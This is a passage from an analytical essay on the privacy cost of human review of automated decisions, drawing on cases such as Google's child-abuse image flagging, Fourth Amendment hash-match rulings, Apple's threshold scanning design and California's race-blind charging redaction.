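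Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018. The state used data it already held to excuse most people from reporting, but the rest had to report their hours, at first only online. More than 18,000 people lost their cover within months. Sommers and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed residents by telephone and estimated that more than 95% of those targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third of those subject to the policy hadn't heard of it. Most of the losses were probably wrongful, and they happened because people didn't supply information rather than because they didn't qualify. HMRC's 73-question child benefit form put a similar burden on parents.

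The 2025 law requires states to use reliable information they already have access to, such as payroll data, and where possible not to ask people for more. If a state cannot confirm that someone qualifies, it must send a notice and keep the person covered for another 30 days. Checking existing records first is sensible, but it also intrudes on people's privacy. The law exempts people with a serious medical condition, a disabling mental disorder or an addiction, and a state can find them without asking by searching the treatments Medicaid has paid for. A woman who takes medication for opioid addiction then keeps her coverage without asking her doctor for a letter, but only because the state has used her prescriptions to classify her as an addict.

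She might prefer that to filling in a form, and losing her medication would almost certainly be worse. But the state can give her some say. It could check payroll records first, and search her medical claims only if those records don't show enough work. It could also let her send a doctor's letter instead.

Database checks also miss people who are paid in cash, and many states receive wage reports only once a quarter. A state that averaged those quarterly wages over the months would repeat Michigan's mistake. Human review is most useful for the people the databases miss, who are also the people the state will need to ask for documents.

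### Proof of identity and the Discord breach

Before an official can accept Irene's payslips, the agency has to know that she sent them. Otherwise someone else could use the review to take over her claim or see her file. Under the GDPR, an organisation may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the identity of someone exercising their data protection rights. The agency should usually not need her passport, because it could send a code to the address where it already pays her allowance or ask her to log in to her existing account.

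Sometimes the identity document is itself the evidence. Discord, an online chat service, closes or restricts accounts if it concludes that the user is too young. A user who disagreed could appeal by sending a photo of an identity document showing their date of birth. In October 2025 Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of an outside customer support company and tried to extort money. Its statement said the break-in may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which the support company had used to review appeals about age. The intruder may also have seen names, email addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards.

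The attackers claimed to have far more identity photos. Discord rejected their figures, calling them part of the extortion attempt. 5CA, the support company Discord named, denied that its systems were involved or that it had handled identity documents for Discord, so public accounts differ on where the breach happened.

The appeals were meant to help people like an adult whom Discord had mistaken for a child. To correct the company's error, she would have had to submit a photo of her passport, which was then kept for longer than an employee needed to read her date of birth. Any appeal needs some evidence, so Discord could not have avoided every risk. But once someone had decided an appeal, the photo was no longer needed for that decision and could still leak. Discord could have deleted the photo and kept a note that an employee had seen proof of age on a certain date.

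### Stored inputs, logs and reviewers' names

Suppose Irene appeals in June against a flag from March. If the agency has since overwritten the March payroll entry, the official will see only the corrected figure of €1,200 and be unable to tell why the program flagged her. To review the decision properly, the agency has to keep the data the program used, including any errors. Keeping the old figure does not breach the accuracy rule if the agency marks it as the figure the program used at the time and no longer calculates her allowance from it.

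The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically so that people can trace how the systems behaved. Organisations using such a system will have to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not cover Irene's program, but the agency would still need some record of its reasons under the GDPR, as Uber found when drivers took it to court.

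Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. If the Australian agencies had deleted theirs that quickly, they would have struggled to work out whom to repay for the unlawful cancellations. But the GDPR forbids organisations to keep identifiable data longer than they need it. A program that checks 50,000 tenants every month makes 600,000 entries a year, nearly all of them about people it never flags. The agency has little reason to keep those people's wage data for years. It could keep a full record of each revocation until the appeal deadline has passed, and keep only the rule version and the result for everyone else. If the agency plans to delete data that Irene needs for a legal claim, she can ask it to keep them.

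Reviews also produce personal data about reviewers. To calculate an official's catch rate, the agency has to record which files that person opened, for how long and what they decided. The AI Act's logging requirements are strictest for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified each match. An agency that collects this data to find out whether its reviews work should be wary of also using it to monitor employees' breaks, since officials who feel watched may keep files open longer without reading them any better.

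The affected person has some right to see these records. A man in Finland who had been both an employee and a customer of a bank asked who had looked at his customer data. In June 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that he was entitled to know when the bank's staff had consulted the data and why. He was not entitled to their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively and the bank took account of the employees' own rights. Irene could therefore check whether an official had opened her file before the agency suspended her allowance, without learning who it was.

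### What a platform may not know about a courier

Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive limits the evidence available for a review. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or to collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. They also may not use these systems to predict whether someone will join a union, or to infer characteristics such as health, religion or migration status. The bans apply even to systems that only support a human decision, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee decide.

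Suppose a platform suspects that a courier is letting his cousin use his account. The courier's phone location on his day off, or his messages to other couriers, might show that he is innocent. The platform's systems are not allowed to collect that location data or process those messages, even to protect him from losing the account. An employee will have to decide with less evidence and may get more cases wrong. The restriction seems justified despite the extra errors, because the platform would have to monitor every courier's free time to have the evidence ready for the few it later accuses.

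The directive also bans systems that identify someone by comparing a face or fingerprint with a database of many people. It is less restrictive about checking a courier's selfie against his own stored photo, although the GDPR's strict rules on biometric data still apply.

Article 7 targets automated systems and does not clearly stop an employee from phoning the courier. If the courier explains that he missed his shifts because he was in hospital, the platform receives health data that its software could not lawfully have inferred. The GDPR restricts how the platform may use this data, but the courier at least decides whether to reveal it. Asking him is more accurate and less intrusive here, provided the employee accepts a reasonable answer without demanding his medical file.

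### Does the system already have all this data?

One objection to counting privacy as a cost of human review is that the automated system has already collected the data. Texas sent DHS the details of 18 million voters, and officials in Travis County then researched 97 of them. DHS would still have received all those records if the county had reviewed nobody. Screening therefore intrudes on far more people than review does.

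The objection is right about reviews that use only data the system used and the organisation would keep anyway. An official who notices that the payroll entry and Irene's application show different dates of birth has collected no new data. But another person has now read her file, which is a separate drawback because people can gossip about what they read or be upset by it.

But reviewers tend to help most when they have evidence the system lacked, and in those cases the objection fails. Irene's program holds only one number, so her payslips are new data. So are the copies of passports that Texans sent to their counties. It makes little difference that another part of the government already had the same papers. When DPS opened its licence files for the secretary of state, it put them to a new use and told election officials something about the immigration history of everyone on the list,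 including people it could not clear.

A system may also have used data without keeping them. If the tax authority only tells the housing agency whether Irene's pay is above €1,500, the agency never learns the amount. An official who wants to understand the flag has to ask for the figure, and Irene's file then contains more than the automated check required.

A review's effect on privacy should be judged against what the organisation would do without it. A voter loses some privacy when a reviewer checks DPS's files, but the check may save her vote if her registration would otherwise be cancelled without notice. If the organisation would otherwise demand her passport by a deadline and send a copy to USCIS, the same check spares her both the deadline and the copy.

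## What happens when a reviewer must look at private material?

A reviewer can clear Irene by checking a payslip, without looking into the rest of her life. But when a company closes an account over a photo or a message, the disputed item is itself private. To decide whether a photo of a naked child shows abuse, a reviewer must look at it, and the child is usually not the account holder.

### A photo taken for a doctor

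The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who photographed his toddler's swollen genitals one Friday night in February 2021 to track an infection. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment the next morning, so his wife sent some to the clinic, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's Android phone had also copied the photos to Google's servers. Two days later, Google disabled his account for "harmful content".

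Google looks for child abuse images in two ways. The older one, hash matching, turns a picture into a short code (a hash) and compares it with the codes of pictures that people have already classified as abuse, so it could not have recognised a photo that Mark had just taken. The other, an AI tool from 2018, estimates whether a new picture shows abuse, and it flagged him. Human moderators then decided that the photos broke Google's rules, according to a later Times report quoted in *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. Mark therefore had the human check that many people in his position ask for.

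The moderators saw the photos but did not know that a nurse had asked for them. Google had consulted paediatricians so that its moderators could recognise medical conditions, and its head of child safety operations told the Times that the moderators had seen no rash or redness. Better medical training might have helped them notice the swelling, but they still would not have known why the photos were taken.

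Mark explained the infection in an appeal, which Google rejected within days without giving reasons. He lost more than a decade of emails and contacts, as well as the records of his son's first years. His phone plan was also with Google, so he lost his number and could no longer receive security codes for other accounts.

In December 2021, Mark learned that the San Francisco police had investigated him. They had used a warrant to obtain his searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos from Google. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore the account.

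### How much of a family's life would clear him?

The investigator had Mark's whole account, but much less might have been enough to clear him. A father in Houston, whom the Times calls Cassio, lost his account over similar photos the day after Mark did. A detective quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google did not restore his account either.

Even those few messages contain a small child's medical history. To use them in an appeal, a father has to send them to the company that has just accused him or let its staff search his mailbox for them, and the child can't consent to either.

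More context can also make an innocent person look worse. When Google went through the rest of Mark's account, it found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, and counted that against him too. Mark could no longer open the video, but he thought it showed a morning with his wife and son when nobody had worn pyjamas. Suppose one innocent family photo in 10,000 looks suspicious to a stranger. An account with 20,000 photos would contain two on average, so a reviewer who looks through everything for an explanation may find new grounds for suspicion.

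Google could have exposed less of Mark's private material by freezing his account, so that he could not delete evidence, and asking him for one message showing that the clinic wanted the photos. An abuser could forge such a message, but the police could check it with the clinic.

Google says people now review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts. It may also examine surrounding content and account data, and can issue a warning or a partial restriction instead of closing the account. Anyone who appeals agrees to let Google review their account's data. Google considers at most two appeals, and the user can add information in the second. This process is better than an unexplained refusal, but the user still has to accept a wider search and can't choose what the reviewer reads.

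Neither father got his account back, but a mother in Colorado recovered hers after four months and an enquiry from the Times. Her nine-year-old son had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and more than that in the first half of 2022, according to a Times report excerpted in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023). If one closure in a thousand was wrong, about 270 people wrongly lost their accounts in 2021. The real share is unknown, and people wrongly accused of this offence have good reason to keep quiet.

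### Who opened the file first?

In the United States, a company's human review can also affect whether the police need a warrant from a judge. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, as long as they go no further. In the leading case, from 1984, FedEx employees opened a damaged package and found bags of white powder. Federal agents could then look inside without a warrant.

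By the same logic, an officer can usually open a photo without a warrant if a Google employee has already viewed it. Courts disagree about photos that only software has matched. Google's system reported four of Luke Wilson's email attachments because they matched pictures that Google staff had seen elsewhere. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's copies, but a police agent did, and then described them in his application for a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021) that the agent had needed a warrant to open them. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four images a year earlier.

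Judge Raggi (2024), in *United States v. Maher*, agreed with the Ninth Circuit and explained that opening a file reveals more than a software match does. The match showed only that two codes were the same. An officer who opened the file could see how many children were in the picture, how old they seemed and whether the suspect was there too. If the match was wrong, the officer would see something innocent and perhaps embarrassing. Raggi contrasted opening the file with a chemical test for cocaine, which reveals only whether a powder is cocaine.

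Two other appeals courts do not require a warrant when the hash match is exact. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the officer is virtually certain to see the same picture a Google employee already saw. It cited an estimate that two different files share a hash by chance only once in 9.2 quintillion cases.

That figure does not measure whether the employee who classified the first picture was right. It may not apply to Google's tool either, since a Google manager told the courts that the tool finds "exact or very similar" images. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), the Fourth Circuit criticised a trial judge for calling the tool exceedingly reliable when the government had offered no evidence that it was. Judge Pan noted in *United States v. Johnson* (July 2026) that Google's video tool can flag a file if any part of it resembles a known video. She knew of no court that had applied the private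 search doctrine to inexact matches, and she left the question open.

| Federal appeals court | Warrant needed to open an exact match? | What happened to the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, 2018 | No | Stood |
| Sixth Circuit, 2020 | No | Stood |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | Yes | Vacated |
| Second Circuit, 2024 | Yes | Stood, because police had acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit, 2026 | Yes | Stood, because the link to the later evidence was too weak |
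| D.C. Circuit, 2026 | Not decided | Stood, because police later relied on a judge's advice |

Defendants have therefore gained less from these rulings than the principle suggests. Courts may accept the good-faith excuse less often as the law becomes better known. A federal trial court in Wisconsin rejected it in 2025, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District Holds That Investigators Violated 4th Amendment* (2025).

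Under the doctrine, a company's human review can remove the need for a warrant. In *Lowers*, Google's software flagged 156 files and an employee viewed 31 of them. Police later opened at least three of the others, according to *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026). Had the employee viewed all 156, police would probably not have needed a warrant for any of them. A company's reviewer can protect an innocent user by dismissing a flag, but a reviewer who wrongly confirms it allows police to open the file without first going to a judge.

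The judge might not add much protection. Raggi thought a hash match may well be enough to justify a warrant, so judges would probably grant most requests. In Mark's case, the San Francisco police had a warrant that covered everything Google held on him.

### Does it matter whether a person or a machine looks?

An older argument about whether software can invade someone's privacy underlies the warrant cases. The American law professor Orin Kerr argued in *Searches and Seizures in a Digital World* (2005) that a search of computer data occurs when a person is exposed to the information, not when a machine processes it. Computers constantly copy and compare files without anyone learning what is in them. If hash matching finds nothing in Irene's holiday photos, no one at Google learns what they show.

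This view does not necessarily favour the police, because if the intrusion occurs when a person looks at a file, that person should need permission to look. Wilson's lawyer, Devin Burstein, relied on the same difference between seeing an image and matching its hash when he told Bloomberg Law, in *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy*: "A picture speaks a thousand words. A hash match speaks a couple."

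Critics of scanning object to what the system can do to people, whether a person or a machine examines the files. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other computer security researchers examined plans to scan files on people's own phones. They warned that such systems search everyone without suspicion, and that a government could have the list of forbidden material extended without users being able to check it. One of the researchers, Jon Callas, told the Times that a family album on a personal device should be a "private sphere". In its *United States v. Wilson* brief, the privacy group EPIC questioned constant scanning by an algorithm that hasn't been shown to be accurate.

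Kerr's argument is strongest for hash matching, which compares each file with a fixed list. It is weaker for the kind of tool that flagged Mark, because that tool interprets every new picture, and weaker still for software that can describe a photo or summarise a year of messages. If such software sent the police a written account of what each picture showed, officers would learn the details that mattered to Raggi without opening a file. None of the appeals rulings above deals with that situation.

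As with the Texas voter lists, the scan covers far more people than the review. But a person already at risk of a police report will usually be better off if a reviewer looks first, provided the reviewer can dismiss the flag. That is a reason to review flagged files, but it doesn't justify scanning everybody's files.

Software can also repeat a reviewer's mistake. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for these reports, adds hashes of newly identified abuse images to a list it shares with technology companies. If an innocent picture got onto the list, software at several companies could flag every exact copy as abuse. When Mark's wife heard that the list was shared, she deleted the photos from her iPhone, afraid that Apple would flag her account too.

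### An employee who watched customers for months

People with access to private material sometimes misuse it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. One employee had spent several months watching thousands of recordings of female customers in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, often for an hour or more a day, according to the complaint as quoted by Good Morning America. A supervisor acted in August 2017 after noticing that he viewed only videos of "pretty girls", and Ring dismissed him. The FTC also alleged that another man watched a female colleague's recordings without permission in 2018.

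The FTC alleged that thousands of employees and contractors had unrestricted access to such recordings, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring*. Even after Ring limited access, it could not tell how many others had watched videos improperly because it had not monitored who opened them, so the known cases are a minimum.

The settlement required Ring to add privacy and security measures, pay $5.8 million, and delete data and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023). The FTC has since sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds, according to Security Magazine's *FTC issues refunds to Ring customers following privacy settlement*.

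The dismissed man was not reviewing flagged accounts, so his case does not show how often reviewers abuse their position. But a review team needs the same kind of access he had. A company can make misuse easier to notice by letting reviewers open only the files attached to an assigned case and having someone else check the access log. Outsiders can also steal files after a reviewer has finished with them, as happened with the identity documents that Discord users submitted for age appeals.

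### The disputed bans at Meta

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, many of them for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*, and over 36,000 signed a petition. They suspected that AI was imposing the bans and rejecting the appeals. Meta acknowledged an error affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Like appeals, complaints cannot establish an error rate, but Meta often reversed a ban after the BBC asked about it, which suggests that a closer look could change the result.

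A human apparently did check one of the cases. In May, Instagram banned a former London teacher whom the BBC calls Ryan. According to the BBC, a human moderator looked at his case in June and confirmed the violation. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong, but banned him again hours after the BBC contacted Meta about him.

Meta did not tell the people the BBC interviewed which post had broken the rules. A 21-year-old woman from Texas could only guess that software had mistaken her and a friend for children in a photo of them in bikini tops. If Meta had identified the photo, she could have sent proof of her friend's age and nothing else. Banned users who don't know which post is at issue can only make a general denial or disclose far more private material than the case requires.

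A reviewer may also see other people's private information. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to private patient support groups for 12 days because Meta said he had broken its cybersecurity rules. A reviewer who read his posts there to check the accusation would also have read about other patients' treatment.

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's ban on an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on these threats only after the journalist complained through people she knew at the company. Its system had failed to protect someone in danger and, according to many of the more than 750 public comments,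 was also banning people who had done nothing wrong.

Many commenters said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Oversight Board considered an appeal ineffective if it put the same information through the same automated process again. It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and companies to prioritise human review in borderline cases. Written reasons also help protect privacy, because the user decides what to reveal. But the case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. Users still cannot bring their own complaints about closed accounts to the Board.

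The Board also criticised the gap between Instagram's mild penalties, such as a ban on live broadcasts, and permanent closure. It suggested a read-only mode for a set period as a penalty. The same mode could give a reviewer time to ask questions while the user keeps their photos and contacts.

### When someone reads a chat with an AI

Conversations with AI systems can be as private as a diary, and companies have people read some of them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to hurt others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, it did not report users at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy. Anthropic said in its 2025 privacy information that its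 staff could not read conversations by default, but designated safety staff could read them to enforce its rules.

Like Google's moderators, these reviewers see the material without knowing the user's circumstances. The same paragraph about a school shooting could come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone planning an attack. The reviewer can look for clues in the user's other chats, but that means reading about their health, marriage or job.

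Failing to report a dangerous user can be far worse than reporting a harmless one. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Canada over chats about violence. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the chats did not show credible or imminent planning. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI changed its reporting criteria and said it would report such an account under the new ones.

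One terrible case cannot show when reviewers should report a chat to the police, because it leaves out everyone who wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 violent chats, and five of the writers intend to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 20 people, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they report 200, including four of the five. The looser rule alerts the police to two more people planning an attack, but it also gives them the private chats of 178 more people who are no danger. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the police followed up with a discreet phone call, but fewer would if they sent armed officers to the door.

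A reviewer should also consider separately whether to close an account and whether to call the police. A user can break a company's rules without being dangerous, and the police may need to know about a threat even if the company keeps the account open.

### The people who have to look

Some of this material harms the people who review it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said that the work had damaged their mental health. The Guardian reported in 2024 that a psychiatrist in Kenya had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for a contractor. They were examined for a lawsuit rather than chosen at random, so the diagnoses do not show how common the disorder is among moderators.

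There is too much material for people to look at everything carefully. The US clearinghouse received 29.3 million reports in 2021, about 80,000 a day, and had 40 analysts. If they had all worked eight hours every day, they would have had an average of about 14 seconds per report. They concentrate on images that nobody has reported before, because these may show a child who is still in danger.

For a company like Google, what reviewers would have to look at is a bigger obstacle than the cost of hiring them. Google sent the clearinghouse 547,875 reports in 2020. Checking them all at one minute each would take about 9,100 hours, or a year's work for five people, though many reports contain several files. Google could easily pay five reviewers, but they would spend the year looking at the sexual abuse of children.

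Hash matching reduces that harm, since one person's judgement of a picture can replace thousands of later viewings. It also spares the child in the picture from being seen by more strangers. But someone still has to judge each new picture, including those a parent took to show a doctor.

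## How can a reviewer decide while seeing less?

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding child abuse images. Its reviewers would have seen nothing from an account until software had matched about 30 of the account's photos. Apple never launched the system, but the published design shows in detail how a threshold can limit what a reviewer sees. An organisation can also hide parts of a file or reveal it in stages.

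### Thirty matches before anyone looks

The system would have checked photos that people uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. It used hash matching, so it would not have flagged a new picture like Mark's.

Under the design described in Apple's security review (2021), each hash in the list of known pictures would have to come from at least two child safety organisations under different governments. A phone would compare every photo with an encrypted copy of this list, without being able to read the result. It would then upload the photo with a "safety voucher", a sealed packet containing the result and a reduced copy of the picture, such as a low-resolution version.

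The seal relied on threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret into shares. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret divided into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares are enough to reveal the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it. Phones would also have added dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches in an account below the threshold.

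Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open the vouchers of the matching photos and no others. A second, independent hash would check the reduced copies, in case someone had altered innocent pictures to cause false matches. A reviewer would then look at the copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report the user, who could appeal. Apple didn't have the original abuse images, so its reviewers would have judged what each picture showed rather than whether it matched the list, and could have caught an innocent picture that two organisations had listed by mistake.

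### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose that software wrongly matches each innocent photo with probability p, and that a mistake about one photo makes a mistake about another no more likely. For an account with n photos, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least t false matches:

P(at least t) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos out of n. Each term is the chance of exactly k false matches, and the sum adds these chances for every k at or above the threshold.

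A hypothetical account with 10,000 innocent photos and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 will have one false match on average. It has a 63% chance of at least one, a 0.37% chance of at least five, and about a 1 in 9 million chance of at least ten. If a company had a million such accounts and opened each one after a single match, its reviewers would look into about 630,000 innocent people. With a threshold of five matches they would look into about 3,700, and with a threshold of ten probably none.

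Apple tested its software on 100 million innocent photos and found three false matches. For the design, it assumed a rate about 33 times higher, one in a million. It expected to set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. According to the formula, that threshold is high enough for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Lewis objected that Apple had not disclosed which photos it tested and that the software might make more mistakes with some kinds of picture than others. Apple had also tested 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults and found no false matches, but a test of that size cannot rule out a true rate of about six in a million, six times what Apple assumed. Even at that rate, 100,000 such pictures would produce only 0.6 false matches on average, so the higher rate would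 not do much harm by itself. The formula's assumption that mistakes are independent is a more serious weakness.

People often take several almost identical photos within a few seconds. Apple designed its software to give visually similar pictures the same hash, so if one of ten such photos of a child in the bath falsely matches, the other nine probably will too. Suppose the 10,000 photos consist of 1,000 bursts of ten, and each burst has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, in which case all ten photos match.

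| Number of false matches | Independent photos | Bursts of ten |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 9.5% |
| At least five | 0.37% | 9.5% |
| At least ten | 1 in 9 million | 9.5% |

The average is still one false match per account, but ten in the same account are now more than 850,000 times as likely. Real photos are less closely related than in this example, and Apple's second hash would have stopped some of these false alarms if it made different mistakes from the first. A designer can also count a whole burst of photos as one match. Even so, a reader can't tell whether to trust a figure like one in a trillion without knowing how the calculation accounts for related photos.

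A threshold also protects some guilty people. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) wrote that the system would miss known abuse images at a moderate rate but would almost certainly notice anyone who stored many of them. If it missed one known image in five and needed 30 matches to open the vouchers, it would catch someone with 50 known images more than 99.9% of the time, but someone with 30 only about 0.1% of the time. It would never catch someone who had only new abuse images, even if those images showed a child still in danger.

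Irene's housing agency could use a threshold too, by opening a file only after her pay had exceeded the limit for two months in a row. This would have spared her the review, because her late wages arrived in a single month. It would not help if the payroll entries belonged to the other Irene Walsh, who gets paid every month, or if the program used an outdated income limit, because the second match would repeat the first one's error. If Irene did earn too much, the agency would pay her for another month before anyone reviewed her file.

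### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple paused the plan after privacy advocates protested, and abandoned it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in a 2023 letter to a campaign group, quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). He wrote that Apple had found the plan "not practically possible to implement" without endangering users' security and privacy. He warned that data thieves could exploit the scanning system, and that it could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of encrypted messages. He also mentioned the risk of false positives.

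In 2021 Apple promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of picture to the list. The writer Nick Heer, quoted in *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning*, noticed that the company later treated such repurposing as a real danger. A threshold limits how many innocent accounts a reviewer opens, but it cannot stop a government from one day making the software look for other material, which is what the critics worried about.

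### Covering up what the reviewer doesn't need

The EDPS checklist recommends that the reviewer's screen mask sensitive data "not strictly necessary" for the review. The official reviewing Irene's case could see her pay for each month while the software hid her union dues and sick days. The checklist doesn't explain how to decide what is necessary or how to test whether the masking works.

Prosecutors in California have tried masking on a large scale, though to reduce racial bias rather than to protect privacy. A criminal charge is also not a revocation, but the technique is the same, and researchers have measured how much it hides.

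California law has required "race-blind charging" since January 2025. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), a prosecutor first reads a version of the police report without anyone's name, stated race or skin colour, and records whether the case should lead to a charge. The same prosecutor then reads the complete file and decides whether to charge. If the two answers differ, the prosecutor must write down why. The law exempts some crimes, including homicide, domestic violence and sex crimes, according to GovTech.

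The prosecutor's office has to redact only the narrative part of the report. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) confirmed this when it ruled that the state must repay counties and cities for the work. Staff with no role in the charging decision may redact by hand, but most offices use software.

The most common program is bc2. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe how it works and how they tested it. They helped develop it, so their assessment is not independent. The program converts a report into text, then a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picks out the narrative and replaces identifying details with labels such as "[Victim 3]", using the same label for the same person throughout. The model has to replace "Will" when it is a name but not when it is a verb, and "black" when it describes a suspect but not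 a jacket. If the rest of the text has changed too much, the program rejects the result and tries again.

Prosecutors used the redaction software bc2 on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Walia and colleagues tested the latest version on 1,067 police reports from across the United States. Redaction reduced the share of narratives containing at least one detail that California requires prosecutors to hide from 98.2% to 3.3%. An early version missed common police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman, which shows why an agency should test redaction software on its own documents. Prosecutors flagged incomplete redaction in 0.7% of reports, but they may not notice or flag every failure.

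### Can the reader still guess?

A street name can reveal a person's race even when the words for race are hidden. Walia and colleagues therefore had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 reports, and used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. To test the predictions, they paired white and non-white people from the same county and measured how often the white person was ranked as more likely to be white. Random guessing would score 0.5.

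| What the prediction could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole report | 0.82 |
| What remains after the redactions the law requires | 0.70 |
| What remains after bc2's redactions | 0.63 |
| County, type of offence and other basic facts | 0.53 |

A prosecutor always knows the basic facts, so 0.53 is about the lowest score masking could reach. On that scale, the redactions the law requires remove about 41% of the avoidable clues. The program removes about two-thirds, because it also masks places, hair and eye colour. These figures assume the software never misses a detail, and an experienced local prosecutor may be better or worse at guessing than the model.

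In an earlier test, reported in *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021), a member of the research team read redacted reports from a pilot at a large American prosecutor's office and guessed whether each suspect was Black. The reader scored 0.65 to 0.70 on a similar scale, hardly better than a prediction based only on the type of crime (0.63). A model that could use everything except the recorded race scored 0.92.

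A screen that hides a benefits claimant's diagnosis but shows regular payments to a cancer clinic still reveals the illness. An agency can find such gaps by asking a few staff to guess the hidden fact from the masked file.

### What masking has changed so far

In the pilot, prosecutors charged about the same share of cases with and without masking, after Chohlas-Wood and colleagues adjusted for other differences. The office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, so there may have been nothing for the masking to correct. Yolo County, which adopted the system in 2021, also found no significant racial difference in its charging decisions, according to *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025).

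A larger randomised trial should give a better answer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered its design in *Blind Justice*, planning for about 49,000 cases at five sites. They also want to know whether prosecutors who see no names or neighbourhoods lose empathy and charge more people of every race. The trial has ended, but the bc2 paper of September 2026 did not include its results.

Masking cannot correct a bias that entered the file before the reviewer saw it. Public defenders told Poggio that police stop and arrest Black people more often, so the cases that reach prosecutors are already unequal. Blind review also takes longer, adding about 20% to the time spent on a case according to estimates from offices that use the free software, though nobody had measured this.

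In Irene's case, masking could even cause a mistake. If the screen hides names, addresses and dates of birth, the official cannot notice that the payroll entry belongs to somebody else. The software could show whether each detail matches, such as "name: same, date of birth: same, address: different". The official would know that something was wrong without learning where either woman lived.

### Start with a yes or no

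An official can also start by checking one fact against an existing record and open more of the file only if doubt remains. The housing agency could ask the tax authority, "Leaving out wages owed for earlier months, did she earn less than €1,500 in March?" If the payroll record lists back pay separately, the answer is yes, and the official can drop the flag without seeing a payslip. If it doesn't, the official asks for her pay in each of the last four months and then, if doubt remains, for the March payslip. The Travis County clerks who used papers the state already held to clear voters stopped at a similar first step.

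California's process also has two stages, but every case goes to the second, even when the prosecutor saw no reason to charge in the first. That makes sense as a check on bias, but a review meant to protect privacy has to be able to stop after the first stage.

The first answer should be enough to clear someone but not to revoke their benefit. A record that shows no back pay may be incomplete, just as British payroll data did not cover self-employed parents. If a "no" only leads to the next stage, someone with a gap in their record loses some privacy but not the benefit. The remaining risk at the first stage is that the record clears someone who is not entitled.

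This rule limits how much privacy the method can protect. Suppose the first question clears half of the wrong flags and none of the correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 flags are wrong, officials still have to look further into 900 cases, or 700 if 600 are wrong. The agency can reduce both numbers by first asking people in writing whether they dispute the flag, since someone who agrees that she earned too much doesn't need a review.

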